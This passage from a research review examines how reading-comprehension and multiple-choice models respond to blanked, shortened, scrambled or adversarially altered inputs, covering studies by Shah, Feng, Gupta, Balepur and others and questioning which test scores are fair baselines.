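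The ten repetitions probably caused much of the damage on the science questions. One of the simpler programs in Clark and colleagues' system searches a large collection of text for a sentence that shares words with both the question and an option, and picks the option whose best sentence gets the highest search score. It answers 66.6% of the questions in a New York science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds correctly. Shared words are thus a good sign of a right answer in this material, and a model trained on it is likely to learn to use them. The overlap is complete when the context, the question and the option are all the same sentence.

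Two other research groups changed only the text of the options. In *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Lin, Zou and Ding (2021) replaced one distractor in each RACE question with an option from elsewhere in the dataset. To find good candidates, they measured how often each of 8,372 unrelated options outscored all four real ones. Their RoBERTa-large model, which also scored options separately, got 84.6% of the unaltered questions right. Its accuracy fell to 29.7% when the new distractor was "A, B and C", and to 79.8% when it was "The passage doesn't tell us the end of the story of the movie".

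The larger fall is weaker evidence about reading than it seems, because a model that is given one option at a time cannot check "A, B and C" when it has no access to A, B and C. It can learn at most how often such options are right in exams, which is presumably often. The fall of 4.8 points is the fairer measure, though the new distractor is literally true of any passage that has no film in it, so it could pass as an answer to a question like "Which of these statements is true?"

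Lin and colleagues also gave 20 people ten unaltered questions and ten with a replaced distractor. They answered 90% of the unaltered questions correctly and 94% of the altered ones. The two sets contained different questions, so the four-point difference means little, but the replacements did not mislead people the way they misled the models.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, went further and replaced every distractor with a sentence from the passage with its words scrambled. BERT's accuracy on the high-school part of RACE fell from 64.7% to 43.3%. On MCScript, which has two-option questions about everyday activities, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 14.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because BERT usually chose the scrambled sentence over the readable right answer.

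On RACE, a sentence unrelated to the passage lowered scores by 4.8 points, scrambled sentences from the passage lowered them by 21 to 27, and the copied question with its copied context lowered them by 39. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and Si and colleagues altered all the distractors at once, but it is consistent with these models relying heavily on matching words. It also shows that monotonicity fails even without the strange context that Shah and colleagues supplied, although that context may well have exaggerated the size of the failure.

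### What remains when the options or the question are blank

The sanity expectation is nearly true by definition, because nobody can do well on an insufficient input except by luck. The only risk is wrongly judging an input to be insufficient, since blanking part of it can still leave enough information to answer the question.

For ARISTO and QASC, Shah and colleagues followed the retrieval methods two earlier teams had used on those questions. Both methods run a separate search for each option and include its text in the query. Clark and colleagues send the question plus one option to a search engine, keep only sentences that share at least one content word with each, and pass up to ten of them to the model. Khot and colleagues begin with the same kind of query and take the top 20 facts. For each fact, they then search for others that connect it to words in the question or option that it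 does not contain.

Blanking the options therefore leaves traces of them in the contexts. One QASC question asks what differential heating of air can be harnessed for. The right option is electricity production, and one distractor is reducing the acidity of food. A successful search for the right option would return the sentence "Wind is used for producing electricity", while a search for the distractor would tend to return sentences about food and acids. A reader who saw the question and each blank option's contexts could still tell which blank to choose. Khot and colleagues report that their search put both annotated facts among the top ten sentences for 44.4% of questions, and at least one for 69.9%. RoBERTa's 50.2% on QASC without options could therefore partly reflect competent reading.

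This problem is hard to fix for models that score each option separately. If every option has the same context, as in RACE, blanking the options makes the inputs identical and the test cannot run. In ARISTO and QASC the contexts differ, but only because the options were used in the search, so the contexts still carry information about the blanked options.

Blanking the question has a similar weakness on these datasets, since the question was also part of the query. Two results give some idea of how much the contexts help. Clark and colleagues retrained a RoBERTa model on the options alone, and it got 37.1%, about 12 points above chance. Shah and colleagues' model got 55.3% on ARISTO with the options and contexts but no question, about 30 points above chance. The test questions and the training differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that telltale wording in the options accounts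 for less than half of the 30 points. Wording should matter even less on QASC, because Khot and colleagues took most of the distractors from the right answers to other questions.

In RACE the passage is the same for every option, so retrieval cannot leak anything. But a passage and four statements are sometimes enough. One of the sample passages in *RACE* is about Alice, who refuses to pay for a letter because the signs that Tom has put on the envelope already tell her his news. One question about it has these options:

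- Tom had told her what the signs meant before leaving.
- Alice was clever and could guess the meaning of the signs.
- Alice had put the signs on the envelope herself.
- Tom had put the signs as Alice had told him to.

Only the first option agrees with the story, so a reader who has never seen the question would still choose correctly. Another question about the same passage asks who thought of using stamps, and its options are the government, Sir Rowland Hill, Alice Brown and Tom. Here the reader needs to know the question to choose correctly.

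It is unclear how many RACE questions resemble the first example, but there must be a good number if models do so well. Si and colleagues found that BERT got about 58% even when they trained it on RACE without the questions. They say people could only guess on such inputs, but the example about Alice contradicts this. RoBERTa's 62.8% is well above chance, but a careful person could also beat chance, so it is the wrong baseline. Shah and colleagues did not ask people to answer the same questions with the same parts missing, so their figures do not distinguish the use of artifacts from sensible inference.

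### Taking away the context

Without any contexts, the model got 49.1% on RACE, 55.8% on QASC and 63.8% on ARISTO. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it may be drawing on stored knowledge but think artifacts are more likely, though they did not test one explanation against the other. For the science questions, stored knowledge is a serious possibility. One exam question in Clark and colleagues' collection asks which equipment will best separate iron filings from black pepper (a magnet). Pupils who take this exam get no supporting passage. The researchers added the retrieved sentences as an aid, so answering correctly without them is not a reading error.

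RACE is different because its questions are about a particular text. Liusie and colleagues found that some reading-comprehension questions can still be answered from world knowledge, but nobody can answer a question such as "Why did Alice return the letter?" without the text.

A model that scores well by answering from memory when it has no context may still follow the context when it has one. Supplying the passage raised accuracy on RACE from 49.1% to 84.8%, so the model was clearly using it. The gain from retrieved sentences was 29.4 points on QASC and 14.5 on ARISTO. The test measures how well the model can answer without the context, while the reading expectation concerns which answer it chooses when given the context.

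### The repair

Shah and colleagues then tried to train a model that would meet their expectations. Part of their approach was to stop comparing the options with each other during training. Ordinary training teaches the model to score the right option above the others in the same question. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 13, 11, 10.5 and 10 are as good as 3, 1, 0.5 and 0. The model therefore doesn't have to learn to give bad options low absolute scores, and an unfamiliar kind of distractor can receive any score.

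The revised training is binary classification, in which the model judges each option on its own as right or wrong. The usual way to turn a single score into a probability is:

```
probability that option i is right = 1 / (1 + exp(−score i))
```

With scores of 13, 11, 10.5 and 10, the model would now give each of the four options a probability of being right close to 1, and training would penalise it for three of them.

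The rest of the remedy was to train the model on corrupted examples, which a program creates during training without any hand labelling. These examples are meant to teach the model that an option is right only if its context, text and question fit together. The program relabels a fifth of the right options as wrong and corrupts the context, the option text or the question, with equal probability. It either blanks the corrupted part or replaces it with a distractor's context, a distractor's text or the previous question, respectively. It also corrupts the context or text of 80% of the distractors, which are already labelled wrong.

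The next table shows accuracy in per cent for the original model, then for binary classification alone, then for binary classification with spoiled examples.

| Input | ARISTO | RACE | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.3 → 75.5 → 75.8 | 84.8 → 83.9 → 83.9 | 85.2 → 84.1 → 82.6 |
| Copied question | 25.4 → 41.6 → 55.5 | 45.8 → 75.1 → 72.4 | 7.9 → 11.1 → 38.0 |
| Options blank | 46.8 → 39.7 → 26.9 | – | 50.2 → 45.8 → 13.7 |
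| Question blank | 55.3 → 51.8 → 35.4 | 62.8 → 60.0 → 12.4 | 34.3 → 39.2 → 12.3 |
| Contexts blank | 63.8 → 61.3 → 42.4 | 49.1 → 49.4 → 20.6 | 55.8 → 54.6 → 34.7 |

Ordinary accuracy fell by between 0.9 and 2.6 points. On RACE and ARISTO, the entire drop came with binary classification. Such a drop is not inevitable, since *Two is Better than Many?* (2022) reports that recasting multiple-choice questions as binary classification significantly improved performance on several datasets.

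The most convincing gain is on the test that replaces one distractor with a copy of the question, because the training examples never included that perturbation. On RACE, all of the improvement came from binary classification, which supports the argument about absolute scores. On QASC, almost all of it came from the spoiled examples. The repaired model still loses 44.6 points on QASC and 20.3 on ARISTO under this perturbation. It violates the monotonicity expectation on every dataset, though less badly than before.

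The gains on blank inputs are less impressive. They came almost entirely from the spoiled examples, which contained the same blanks that Shah and colleagues used in the tests. A model can learn that a blank question means "wrong" without learning to read questions more carefully. Other researchers have trained models against different kinds of nonsensical input, and testing this model on one of those would have been more informative.

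Lin and colleagues tested whether their repair carried over to new cases. They added a fifth option to each RACE training question, drawn at random from the 400 unrelated options that had misled the models most. The retrained models also became less susceptible to 600 other misleading options not used in training. The smaller RoBERTa model then scored 72.3% on unaltered questions, 1.5 points lower than before, and 77.8% when the sentence about the film replaced a real distractor. Accuracy should rise when an obviously wrong distractor replaces a plausible one.

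The published steps would also mislabel some RACE examples. They spoil some right options by swapping in a distractor's context, but in RACE every option has the same passage, so the swap changes nothing. Unless the program made an exception that the steps leave out, about one right option in 30 was unchanged but labelled "wrong". The repaired model scored 83.9% on RACE with or without the spoiled examples, so any harm must have been slight.

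### Scoring below chance

With blank questions, the repaired model scores 12.4% on RACE. Shah and colleagues mark lower scores as better on this test and take the result as a sign that the model no longer relies on dataset bias, even though 12.4% is below the chance level of 25%.

Bad luck cannot explain the gap. The RACE development set, which Shah and colleagues used, has 4,887 questions. Random guessing would get about 1,222 of them right, and between 1,162 and 1,281 in 95% of attempts. The model got about 606. A fixed habit, such as always choosing the first option, would not explain the gap either, because the first option would have to be correct half as often as expected.

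One explanation is that the model still identifies the option that is probably right, and gives it a low score. Shah and colleagues write in the body of the paper that the question in a spoiled example changes for all the options at once, but in the appendix's step-by-step procedure it changes only for the right option. If they followed the appendix, every blank question in training was paired with an option that fitted the passage, never with a distractor, and the label was always "wrong". The model could easily have learned to give the lowest score to the option that fits the passage best when the question is missing.

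A small calculation shows that this could produce a score of the right size. The original model, given no question, chose the right option 62.8% of the time. Suppose the repaired model recognises the same favourite, rules it out and picks at random from the other three. It can be right only when the favourite was wrong, and then only one time in three:

```
(1 − 0.628) / 3 = 0.124
```

The agreement to the last digit is a coincidence, since the model's 60.0% score after binary classification alone would give 13.3%. The same effect does not appear on every dataset. With blank questions, the repaired model scores 12.3% on QASC, where chance is 12.5%, but well above chance on ARISTO. Dataset size may be the reason. The procedure in the appendix blanks the question for one correct option in 30, which gives about 2,900 examples in each pass through the RACE training set but only about 270 in QASC.

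The other possible explanation is how the researchers counted ties. The repaired model should reject every option when the question is blank, and if it gives several options exactly the same score, the researchers need a rule for scoring the tie. Clark and colleagues give a system 1/N of a point when N options tie for first place and the right one is among them, which on average equals guessing among those options. Shah and colleagues state no rule. If half the questions ended in ties that the scoring program counted as wrong, and the model guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be 12.5%. This is arithmetically possible but less likely, because scores are long decimals and different option texts rarely produce identical ones. Clark and colleagues describe ties as very rare.

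The two explanations lead to different predictions about the option with the lowest score. If the model is avoiding answers it recognises as correct, that option should be the right one far more than 25% of the time. If ties are responsible, it should not. Shah and colleagues report only accuracy, so the question remains unresolved, but avoidance fits the training procedure better. If avoidance is the explanation, the model still gets a great deal of information about the answer from the passage and options, and the repair has changed how it uses that information.

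Either way, the right target for a sanity test is the score of a reader who has the same incomplete input. That score is 25% for an option list like the government, Sir Rowland Hill, Alice Brown and Tom, and much higher for the four statements about the signs. Aiming for the lowest possible score would be wrong, because a model would have to identify every correct answer to avoid them all and get 0% on RACE without questions. A model that judges options one by one could also be scored on how often it rejects all of them. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because it counts the highest-scoring option as the model's answer even when the model gives that option a near-zero probability of being correct.

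## Questions reduced to nonsense

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted a question's words one at a time, rather than all at once, for as long as the model kept its answer. They called this input reduction and first used it to check heatmaps, which explain a model's answer by highlighting the words that influenced it most. If the heatmaps are right, the words left at the end should look important to a reader too. The remaining words usually looked like nonsense, but the model was still confident.

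### Deleting the least important word

A word's importance is the drop in the model's confidence in its original answer when the tester leaves that word out:

```
importance of word i  =  confidence with all the current words  −  confidence without word i
```

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the full question and note its answer.
2. Compute the importance of every remaining word.
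3. Delete the least important one.
4. Run the model again. If the answer is the same, return to step 2. If it has changed, put the last word back and stop.

To save time, Feng and colleagues estimated importance from the model's gradients, which show how strongly the output responds to each word. The estimate gave the same words as the exact calculation.

For SQuAD they used DrQA, a reading model older than BERT, and shortened only the question. One passage says that the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and that the Broncos practised at Stanford University. DrQA gives one confidence for the start of its answer and one for the end. It answered "Stanford University" every time:

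| Question | Confidence (start, end) |
|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 90%, 89% |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 92%, 88% |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 91%, 88% |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 92%, 89% |
| Where did practice the Super? | 94%, 90% |
| Where did practice Super? | 93%, 90% |
| did practice Super? | 40%, 50% |

The question becomes unanswerable on the second line, because without "Broncos" it could be about either team. A reader would have to guess between two places, so a sensible confidence would be about 50%. The model's confidence stays near 90% until "Where" is removed.

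A word's importance also depends on which other words remain in the question. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one deletion step and the least important at the next. A series of deletions that each look harmless can therefore reduce a question to nonsense.

Feng and colleagues also searched for the shortest possible questions by following up to five orders of deletion at once. This search cut "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%. The average SQuAD question shrank to 2.27 words, and confidence fell only slightly. On VQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, the average reduced question had 2.30 words, and confidence rose.

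### What people make of the remaining words

Feng and colleagues gave crowdworkers 200 examples from each task, all of which the model had answered correctly. The search never changes the model's answer, so its accuracy is perfect before and after by design. The informative results are the question lengths, the model's confidence and the workers' scores. On SQuAD, the workers' F1 fell from 80.6 with the full questions to 31.7 with the reduced ones. When the workers compared a reduced question with one of the same length made by deleting words at random, they preferred the reduced one 53.7% of the time, which is close to chance.

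The results on SNLI are more mixed. In this dataset, the model classifies whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. In one pair, the first sentence describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street. The search reduced the second sentence to "dancing", and the model still labelled it a contradiction with 71% confidence, which is plainly wrong because the first sentence says they are dancing. But on pairs whose correct label was "neutral", the workers' accuracy fell only from 55.4% to 52.7% after the reduction. "Neutral" is a defensible label for a meaningless fragment, which neither follows from a sentence nor contradicts it, so Feng and colleagues' claim that the reduced examples support no label at all is too strong here.

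Input reduction is also a worst-case test, because the search looks for leftover words that preserve the answer. In *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) instead removed SQuAD questions completely, and BERT's F1 fell from 88.0 to 10.2. The two tests used different models, but it seems that a model usually needs a few words of the question and the search is good at finding them.

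When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI examples to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction as the original model 81.3% of the time. They attribute the models' behaviour on reduced examples mainly to overconfidence, but this agreement suggests that both models had also learned the same artifacts from the dataset.

### Words and sentences in the wrong order

*BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) tested nine ways of turning a sentence into nonsense. Some keep all the words but sort, reverse or shuffle them, with the sorting done alphabetically. Others delete or replace the less important half of the words. The tasks were classification (entailment, duplicate questions and sentiment) rather than question answering.

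Gupta and colleagues argue that nonsense has no right label, so a reliable model would choose at random and with low confidence. On MNLI, an entailment dataset with three labels, such a model would repeat its original prediction about 33% of the time. When the words of the second sentence were sorted alphabetically, RoBERTa-base repeated its prediction 79.1% of the time, with an average confidence of 94.9%. In one pair, sorting changed "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past." to "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the", and the model's probability for "entailment" went from 99% to 97%.

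A patient reader can rebuild that sentence, and then the original label is right. Gupta and colleagues asked crowdworkers to reconstruct 450 transformed pairs as well as they could and then label them. The workers got 35% right, compared with 77% of ordinary pairs. The 35% covers all nine transformations, including one that leaves a single word. But if the workers got the sorted, reversed and shuffled pairs right more often and merely guessed on the other six kinds, their score on those three would still have been only about 38%. So people seem to find reordered sentences hard, at least at the speed of paid crowdwork.

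One of the nine transformations is a poor test. It replaces the second sentence with a copy of the first, with the words sorted alphabetically. Anyone who recognised the copy would answer "entailment", because every sentence entails itself. RoBERTa gave that answer 90.5% of the time, and Gupta and colleagues treat it as a failure.

Models trained only on sentences with their words shuffled reached about 97% of the usual accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs, so word order evidently contributes little to the score on this dataset. It matters more in question answering. When Shinoda and colleagues shuffled the words within every sentence of SQuAD's passages and questions, BERT's F1 fell from 88.0 to 26.5, and people scored 10.8 on the shuffled text.

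In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) shuffled the order of the sentences in each passage. BERT's F1 fell from 75.6 to 70.5 on SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that can't be answered from the passage, and from 58.7 to 38.7 on TriviaQA, which has much longer passages. They conclude that many questions don't require the model to understand a passage's structure.

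Whether the answer should stay the same when the sentences are reordered depends on the question. In the harbour passage from earlier, Marta is first in any order, because the text gives her time as half past eight. But the meaning of "Jonas came ten minutes later" depends on the sentence before it. If that sentence is the one about Elena, Jonas arrives at nine and the answer to "Who came second?" changes from Jonas to Elena, so a model that kept answering "Jonas" would be wrong.

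### Three ways to respond to nonsense

A tester could check the sanity expectation by looking for low accuracy, low confidence or a refusal to answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions that a model should not answer directly, defines declining broadly to include "I don't know", other expressions of high uncertainty, and pointing out what is wrong with the question.

These responses don't always occur together. Suppose a model has to label garbled sentence pairs whose three original labels were equally common. Accuracy is how often the model gives the label that was correct before the garbling.

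| The model's response to every garbled pair | Accuracy | Confidence | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Neutral", at 99% | 33% | High | No |
| The original right label, at 34% | 100% | Low | No |
| "Invalid", an added fourth label, at 99% | 0% | High | Yes |

The last response is the most useful to someone who sent garbled text by mistake, but it would fail a test for low confidence. Gupta and colleagues' results include a milder case of the first. When they overwrote half the words with copies of an important one, RoBERTa repeated its MNLI prediction only 49.7% of the time, but its average confidence was 90.5%.

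Accuracy and declining also come apart in Sen and Saffari's tests with missing words. They trained a BERT model on each of five datasets and then gave it only part of each question. The figures are F1 scores:

| Dataset | No question | First word | First half | Full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 49.5 | 22.8 | 36.4 | 75.6 |
| Natural Questions | 32.7 | 50.3 | 61.4 | 73.5 |
| TriviaQA | 30.4 | 31.8 | 45.8 | 58.7 |
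| QuAC | 20.2 | 22.4 | 25.2 | 33.3 |
| NewsQA | 13.4 | 26.3 | 43.6 | 60.1 |

On SQuAD 2.0, the model scored more than twice as high with no question as with only the question's first word. About half the questions in this test set have no answer, and declining those earns full credit, so a model that declined every question would score about 50. Sen and Saffari attribute the higher score mainly to success on the unanswerable questions. The model was therefore probably declining nearly everything when it had no question, which is the right response even though it raised the score. Given a single word such as "Who", it answered more often and was wrong more often.

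The first word of a question carries some information about the answer. Sen and Saffari wrote a simple program that returns the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when" and so on. It scored 35.9 on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches. BERT scored 50.3 when given only the first word, and part of that score could come from the same method, which a person given only that word would also use.

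### Training models to be unsure

Feng and colleagues tried to repair their models by raising the entropy of their answers to reduced questions. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. With four options at 25% each it is 1.39. With one option at 97% and three at 1% it is 0.17. The extra training maximised a sum of two terms:

```
log-probability of the right answer on ordinary questions
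    +  λ × entropy of the answers to reduced questions
```

The number λ sets the weight of the second term. Accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions rose from 77.4% to 78.0%. The average length of the reduced questions grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words. The question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", and the model's confidence in its answer was 52%. People's F1 on the reduced questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6, still well below the 80.6 they got with full questions. Training on randomly shortened questions of the same length did not help.

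Gupta and colleagues also taught a model to reject nonsense, by adding an "invalid" label and training on all nine kinds. On MNLI it caught 97.1% of the nonsense, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 87.3% to 85.4%. Rejecting the original model's answers whenever its confidence was below a threshold caught only 58.0%, because that model gave nonsense high confidence too. Training transferred unevenly to new kinds of nonsense. A model trained to reject only sorted sentences caught 99.8% of reversed ones but 29.3% of those with deleted words.

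Shinoda and colleagues asked whether this kind of training improves a model's reading comprehension. They raised the entropy for four perturbations of SQuAD and recorded BERT's results before and after training on all four. The maximum entropy is 11.9 (2 × ln 384), because the model chooses a start and an end from 384 positions each.

| SQuAD input | F1, people | F1, BERT | Entropy, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
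| Unchanged | 91.2 | 88.0 → 88.0 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Function words deleted | 28.1 | 54.2 → 31.1 | 3.4 → 11.9 |
| Question deleted | 0.1 | 10.2 → 7.9 | 7.0 → 11.9 |
| Words shuffled | 10.8 | 26.5 → 19.1 | 3.5 → 11.9 |
| Sentences shuffled | 53.2 | 83.9 → 83.9 | 1.4 → 1.5 |

When the function words are deleted from the questions, the retrained model spreads its probability almost uniformly across the possible answers, but its F1 is still 31.1. The right answer must often be slightly more probable than hundreds of others. The model therefore passes a test for low confidence while scoring slightly higher than people and far higher than random guessing.

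Training on one perturbation often had little effect on the model's response to another. Training BERT on deleted questions alone raised its entropy on text without function words only from 3.4 to 3.7. However, training it on text without function words raised its entropy on shuffled words from 3.5 to 10.5.

Training on the perturbed texts also did not improve the models' performance on new material. Shinoda and colleagues tested them on five datasets from other sources and on Jia and Liang's passages with a misleading sentence added. After training on all four perturbations, most scores changed by about two points or less, but RoBERTa-base fell from 61.8 to 25.3 on Natural Questions and from 30.7 to 14.4 on SearchQA. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the perturbed texts are too unnatural for what the models learn from them to carry over to real texts.

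The human scores may also have set the wrong target. One example with the function words removed reads "NFL team represented AFC Super Bowl 50?", and the shortened passage still names the Denver Broncos as the AFC champion. Most readers could answer this, so an F1 of 28.1 for people is surprisingly low. The 91.2 for unchanged text comes from the SQuAD leaderboard, not from the same workers. Those workers could also leave an answer empty, so some of the gap may reflect how much effort they made. If the input is readable, training a model to be unsure about it penalises the model for understanding it.

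### Scrambled text that a model can read

An input can contain the answer even when people fail to find it. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled all the letters within each word, so that a sentence about a golfer began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". GPT-4 restored such sentences almost perfectly, removing 95% of the edit distance (the number of single-character changes separating a text from the original).

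They also asked multiple-choice questions about the scrambled text, using 346 questions on news from March to August 2023 that the models were unlikely to have memorised. To allow for lucky guesses and background knowledge, they measured accuracy a third time with random letters in place of the real ones:

```
benefit kept  =  (accuracy, scrambled − accuracy, random letters)
                 / (accuracy, original − accuracy, random letters)
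```

GPT-4 kept 87.8% of the benefit. A tester who expected it to fail because many people would fail would have counted skilled reading as a fault. The random-letter version is a much better sanity test because it actually removes the information.

However, Cao and colleagues kept the words in order, so their result is weak evidence about sorted or shuffled sentences. Scrambling letters also destroys less information than it appears to, since *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reports that few words become indistinguishable when scrambled, as "form" and "from" do.

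Restoring scrambled text to its original order is harder. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,543 fixed four-character expressions from Chinese, Japanese and Korean, because scrambled sentences often have several valid solutions. Twelve models received all 23 wrong orders of each expression. Random rearrangement would succeed about 4% of the time. Without step-by-step reasoning, the best model restored 31.1% and GPT-4o 23.3%. Reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 20.1% to 62.2% but lowered one small model from 15.8% to 12.6%. The models often explained an expression correctly without restoring its order, so failing to unscramble an expression does not prove that a model doesn't understand it. The tests ended in January 2026, so they exclude newer models.

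Word order matters little for some tasks. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that models given written reasoning with all its words shuffled still scored between 62% and 90% on problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics contest. They scored at most 2.7% when random words replaced the originals. Since written reasoning usually includes its final result, the models may have only had to find the right number among the words.

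In other tests, word order clearly affects language models' behaviour. In *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), shuffling a pruned prompt changed the model's continuation almost completely, with an overlap score of 0.02. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared how pairs of models represent the same sentences internally. The similarity was 0.47 for intact sentences and 0.44 when one model received a paraphrase, but 0.22 when it received scrambled words. An unchanged answer to a shuffled question therefore doesn't establish that a model is insensitive to word order, since the task may not require it.

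### Shortened prompts in 2025 and 2026

Users now pay for each token of a prompt, so researchers have studied deleting tokens to save money. Their goal is an unchanged answer, which Feng and colleagues called a pathology. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) reports that removing the least important 20% of a prompt preserved performance for most models on four tasks. It also notes that people can often understand telegraphic language.

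*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) comes closest to input reduction. Its program shortens prompts that contain worked examples as long as the output keeps its meaning. It removed 65.3% of the characters on average, and up to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. Larger models generally tolerated more deletion. Tolerating such deletion is easier to defend than answering a question reduced to "did", because worked examples only illustrate a task, and a capable model may not need them.

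*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) removes words from questions by part of speech, regardless of how this affects the answer. The mildest level deletes articles, prepositions and similar words, and would turn the harbour question into "Who reached harbour first?" The next level keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers, leaving "reached harbour". A reader would easily understand the first version but could not recover the question from the second.

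The tests covered eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and five datasets. Accuracy dropped even at the mildest level of deletion and fell as low as single digits at deeper levels. These models therefore do not keep the same answers regardless of how much of the question is missing, though a fixed deletion is a gentler test than a search for the worst case. Replies also grew longer, by an average of 18 tokens for GPT-5.4 and about 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the mildest level. A reply gets credit only if a program finds the right answer in it, so a model that asked for the missing words would score zero, the same as one that guessed wrongly.

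A right answer to an incomplete question can also come from memory. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites a finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a problem from the MATH-500 benchmark, reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases. Researchers often take this as a sign that the model saw the problems in training, but a model can also predict missing words it has never seen. On AIME 2026, which is newer than all the models tested, 6.2% of completions were still exact when the models were given the first 80% of a problem.

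## Answering from the options alone

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained reading-comprehension models on data in which they had made either the question or the passage useless, by giving each passage a random question or filling the passages with gibberish. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of simple stories generated from templates, a model with only the passage got more than half the answers right. The Children's Book Test asks for a word missing from a sentence and supplies the 20 preceding sentences and ten candidates. For missing verbs, one model got 55.7% from the sentence alone and 52.5% with the passage as well. On SQuAD, scores were much lower when either input was missing, with an F1 of 4.0 for the question alone, 14.8 for the passage alone and 79.1 for both.

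The result on verbs may be due to the task rather than the model. A fluent reader can often guess a missing verb from the rest of its sentence, so the task may not require the passage. Kaushik and Lipton recommend that anyone who publishes a dataset also publish the scores for partial inputs.

### Large language models without the question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave large language models only the four answer options. They put 5 to 25 worked examples in each prompt, also showing only the options and the correct letter, and did not train the models for the task. The models were LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and the much smaller Phi-2. The questions came from ARC (school science), MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description).

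In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models significantly beat a majority baseline, which always answers with the letter that is most often correct. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 scored 58.5%, about 33 points above the baseline.

HellaSwag is unusual because people wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the two may differ in style. When trained on the options alone, T5-Large, an older model, scored 72.1% on HellaSwag but only about the baseline on ARC. HellaSwag therefore contains artifacts that a model can learn from the dataset itself. On ARC, the large models were probably using something they had learned elsewhere.

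Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations, starting with memorisation. They kept the question but removed every difference between the options by listing the right answer four times, leaving the options blank or omitting them. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and only one result was even slightly above the baseline. However, the test detects only this kind of memorisation. A model that had seen the question and answer without the letters, for example on a flashcard website, would fail the test but might still recognise the right option in a list.

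Another possibility is that the options contain cues. A model might distrust any option with "always" in it, or it might compare the options and notice that three numbers are odd and one is even. To separate these, the researchers showed the model one option at a time, asked whether it was true or false, and converted the answers into a score:

```
1/4   if the model calls no option true
0     if it calls some options true, but not the right one
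1/n   if it calls n options true, including the right one
```

On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower when they saw one option at a time than when they saw all four together, which suggests that they compare options. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time. Converting true-or-false judgments into scores probably understates how much the models can infer from single options, since a model that labels two options true gets half a point even if it is much more confident in the right one.

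The last explanation is that the model infers the question from the options. The researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as the options-only prompt. Replacing the invented question with a random one from the test set lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases, so the models were using the questions they had written. The invented-question and options-only methods also tended to succeed on the same items, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

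The researchers then read some of the questions LLaMA-2 invented for ARC, 50 from cases it answered correctly and 50 from cases it answered incorrectly. Of the first 50, 43 were answerable from the options, and 42% of those 43 matched the original question in meaning. None of the second 50 matched. Some matches were easy to produce. In one of Mixtral's, all four options began with the word "Antibodies", and the model guessed that the question was about what antibodies do.

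In another sample of 100, 57 invented questions were answerable but different from the original. A person who answered them scored 0.293 on average. Balepur and colleagues point out that this is above the 0.25 expected from guessing. With only 57 questions, though, the difference could easily be due to chance. An invented question seems to help mainly when it is close to the real one. Balepur and colleagues conclude that inference explains part of the models' success and that artifacts may explain the rest.

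### Three containers and an apple core

One ARC item has these options:

- A glass bottle
- A metal can
- A plastic bottle
- An apple core

All four options are things people throw away, but only the apple core rots, so a question about decay is a good guess. Mixtral guessed "Which of the following is most likely to be biodegradable?" and chose the apple core. The real question is which of the four will decay fastest.

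Other questions would fit the same list. The answer would be the glass bottle if the question asked what shatters when dropped, or the metal can if it asked what conducts electricity. Suppose a reader who hasn't seen the question thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer is the apple core, and divides the other 40% among the containers. The reader should pick the apple core and would expect to be right 60% of the time.

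The same reasoning can fail. Another item offers aluminum, copper, plastic and water. LLaMA-2 reasonably guessed that the question asked for the best conductor of electricity and chose copper. The real question asked which was least likely to let electricity flow, so the answer was plastic.

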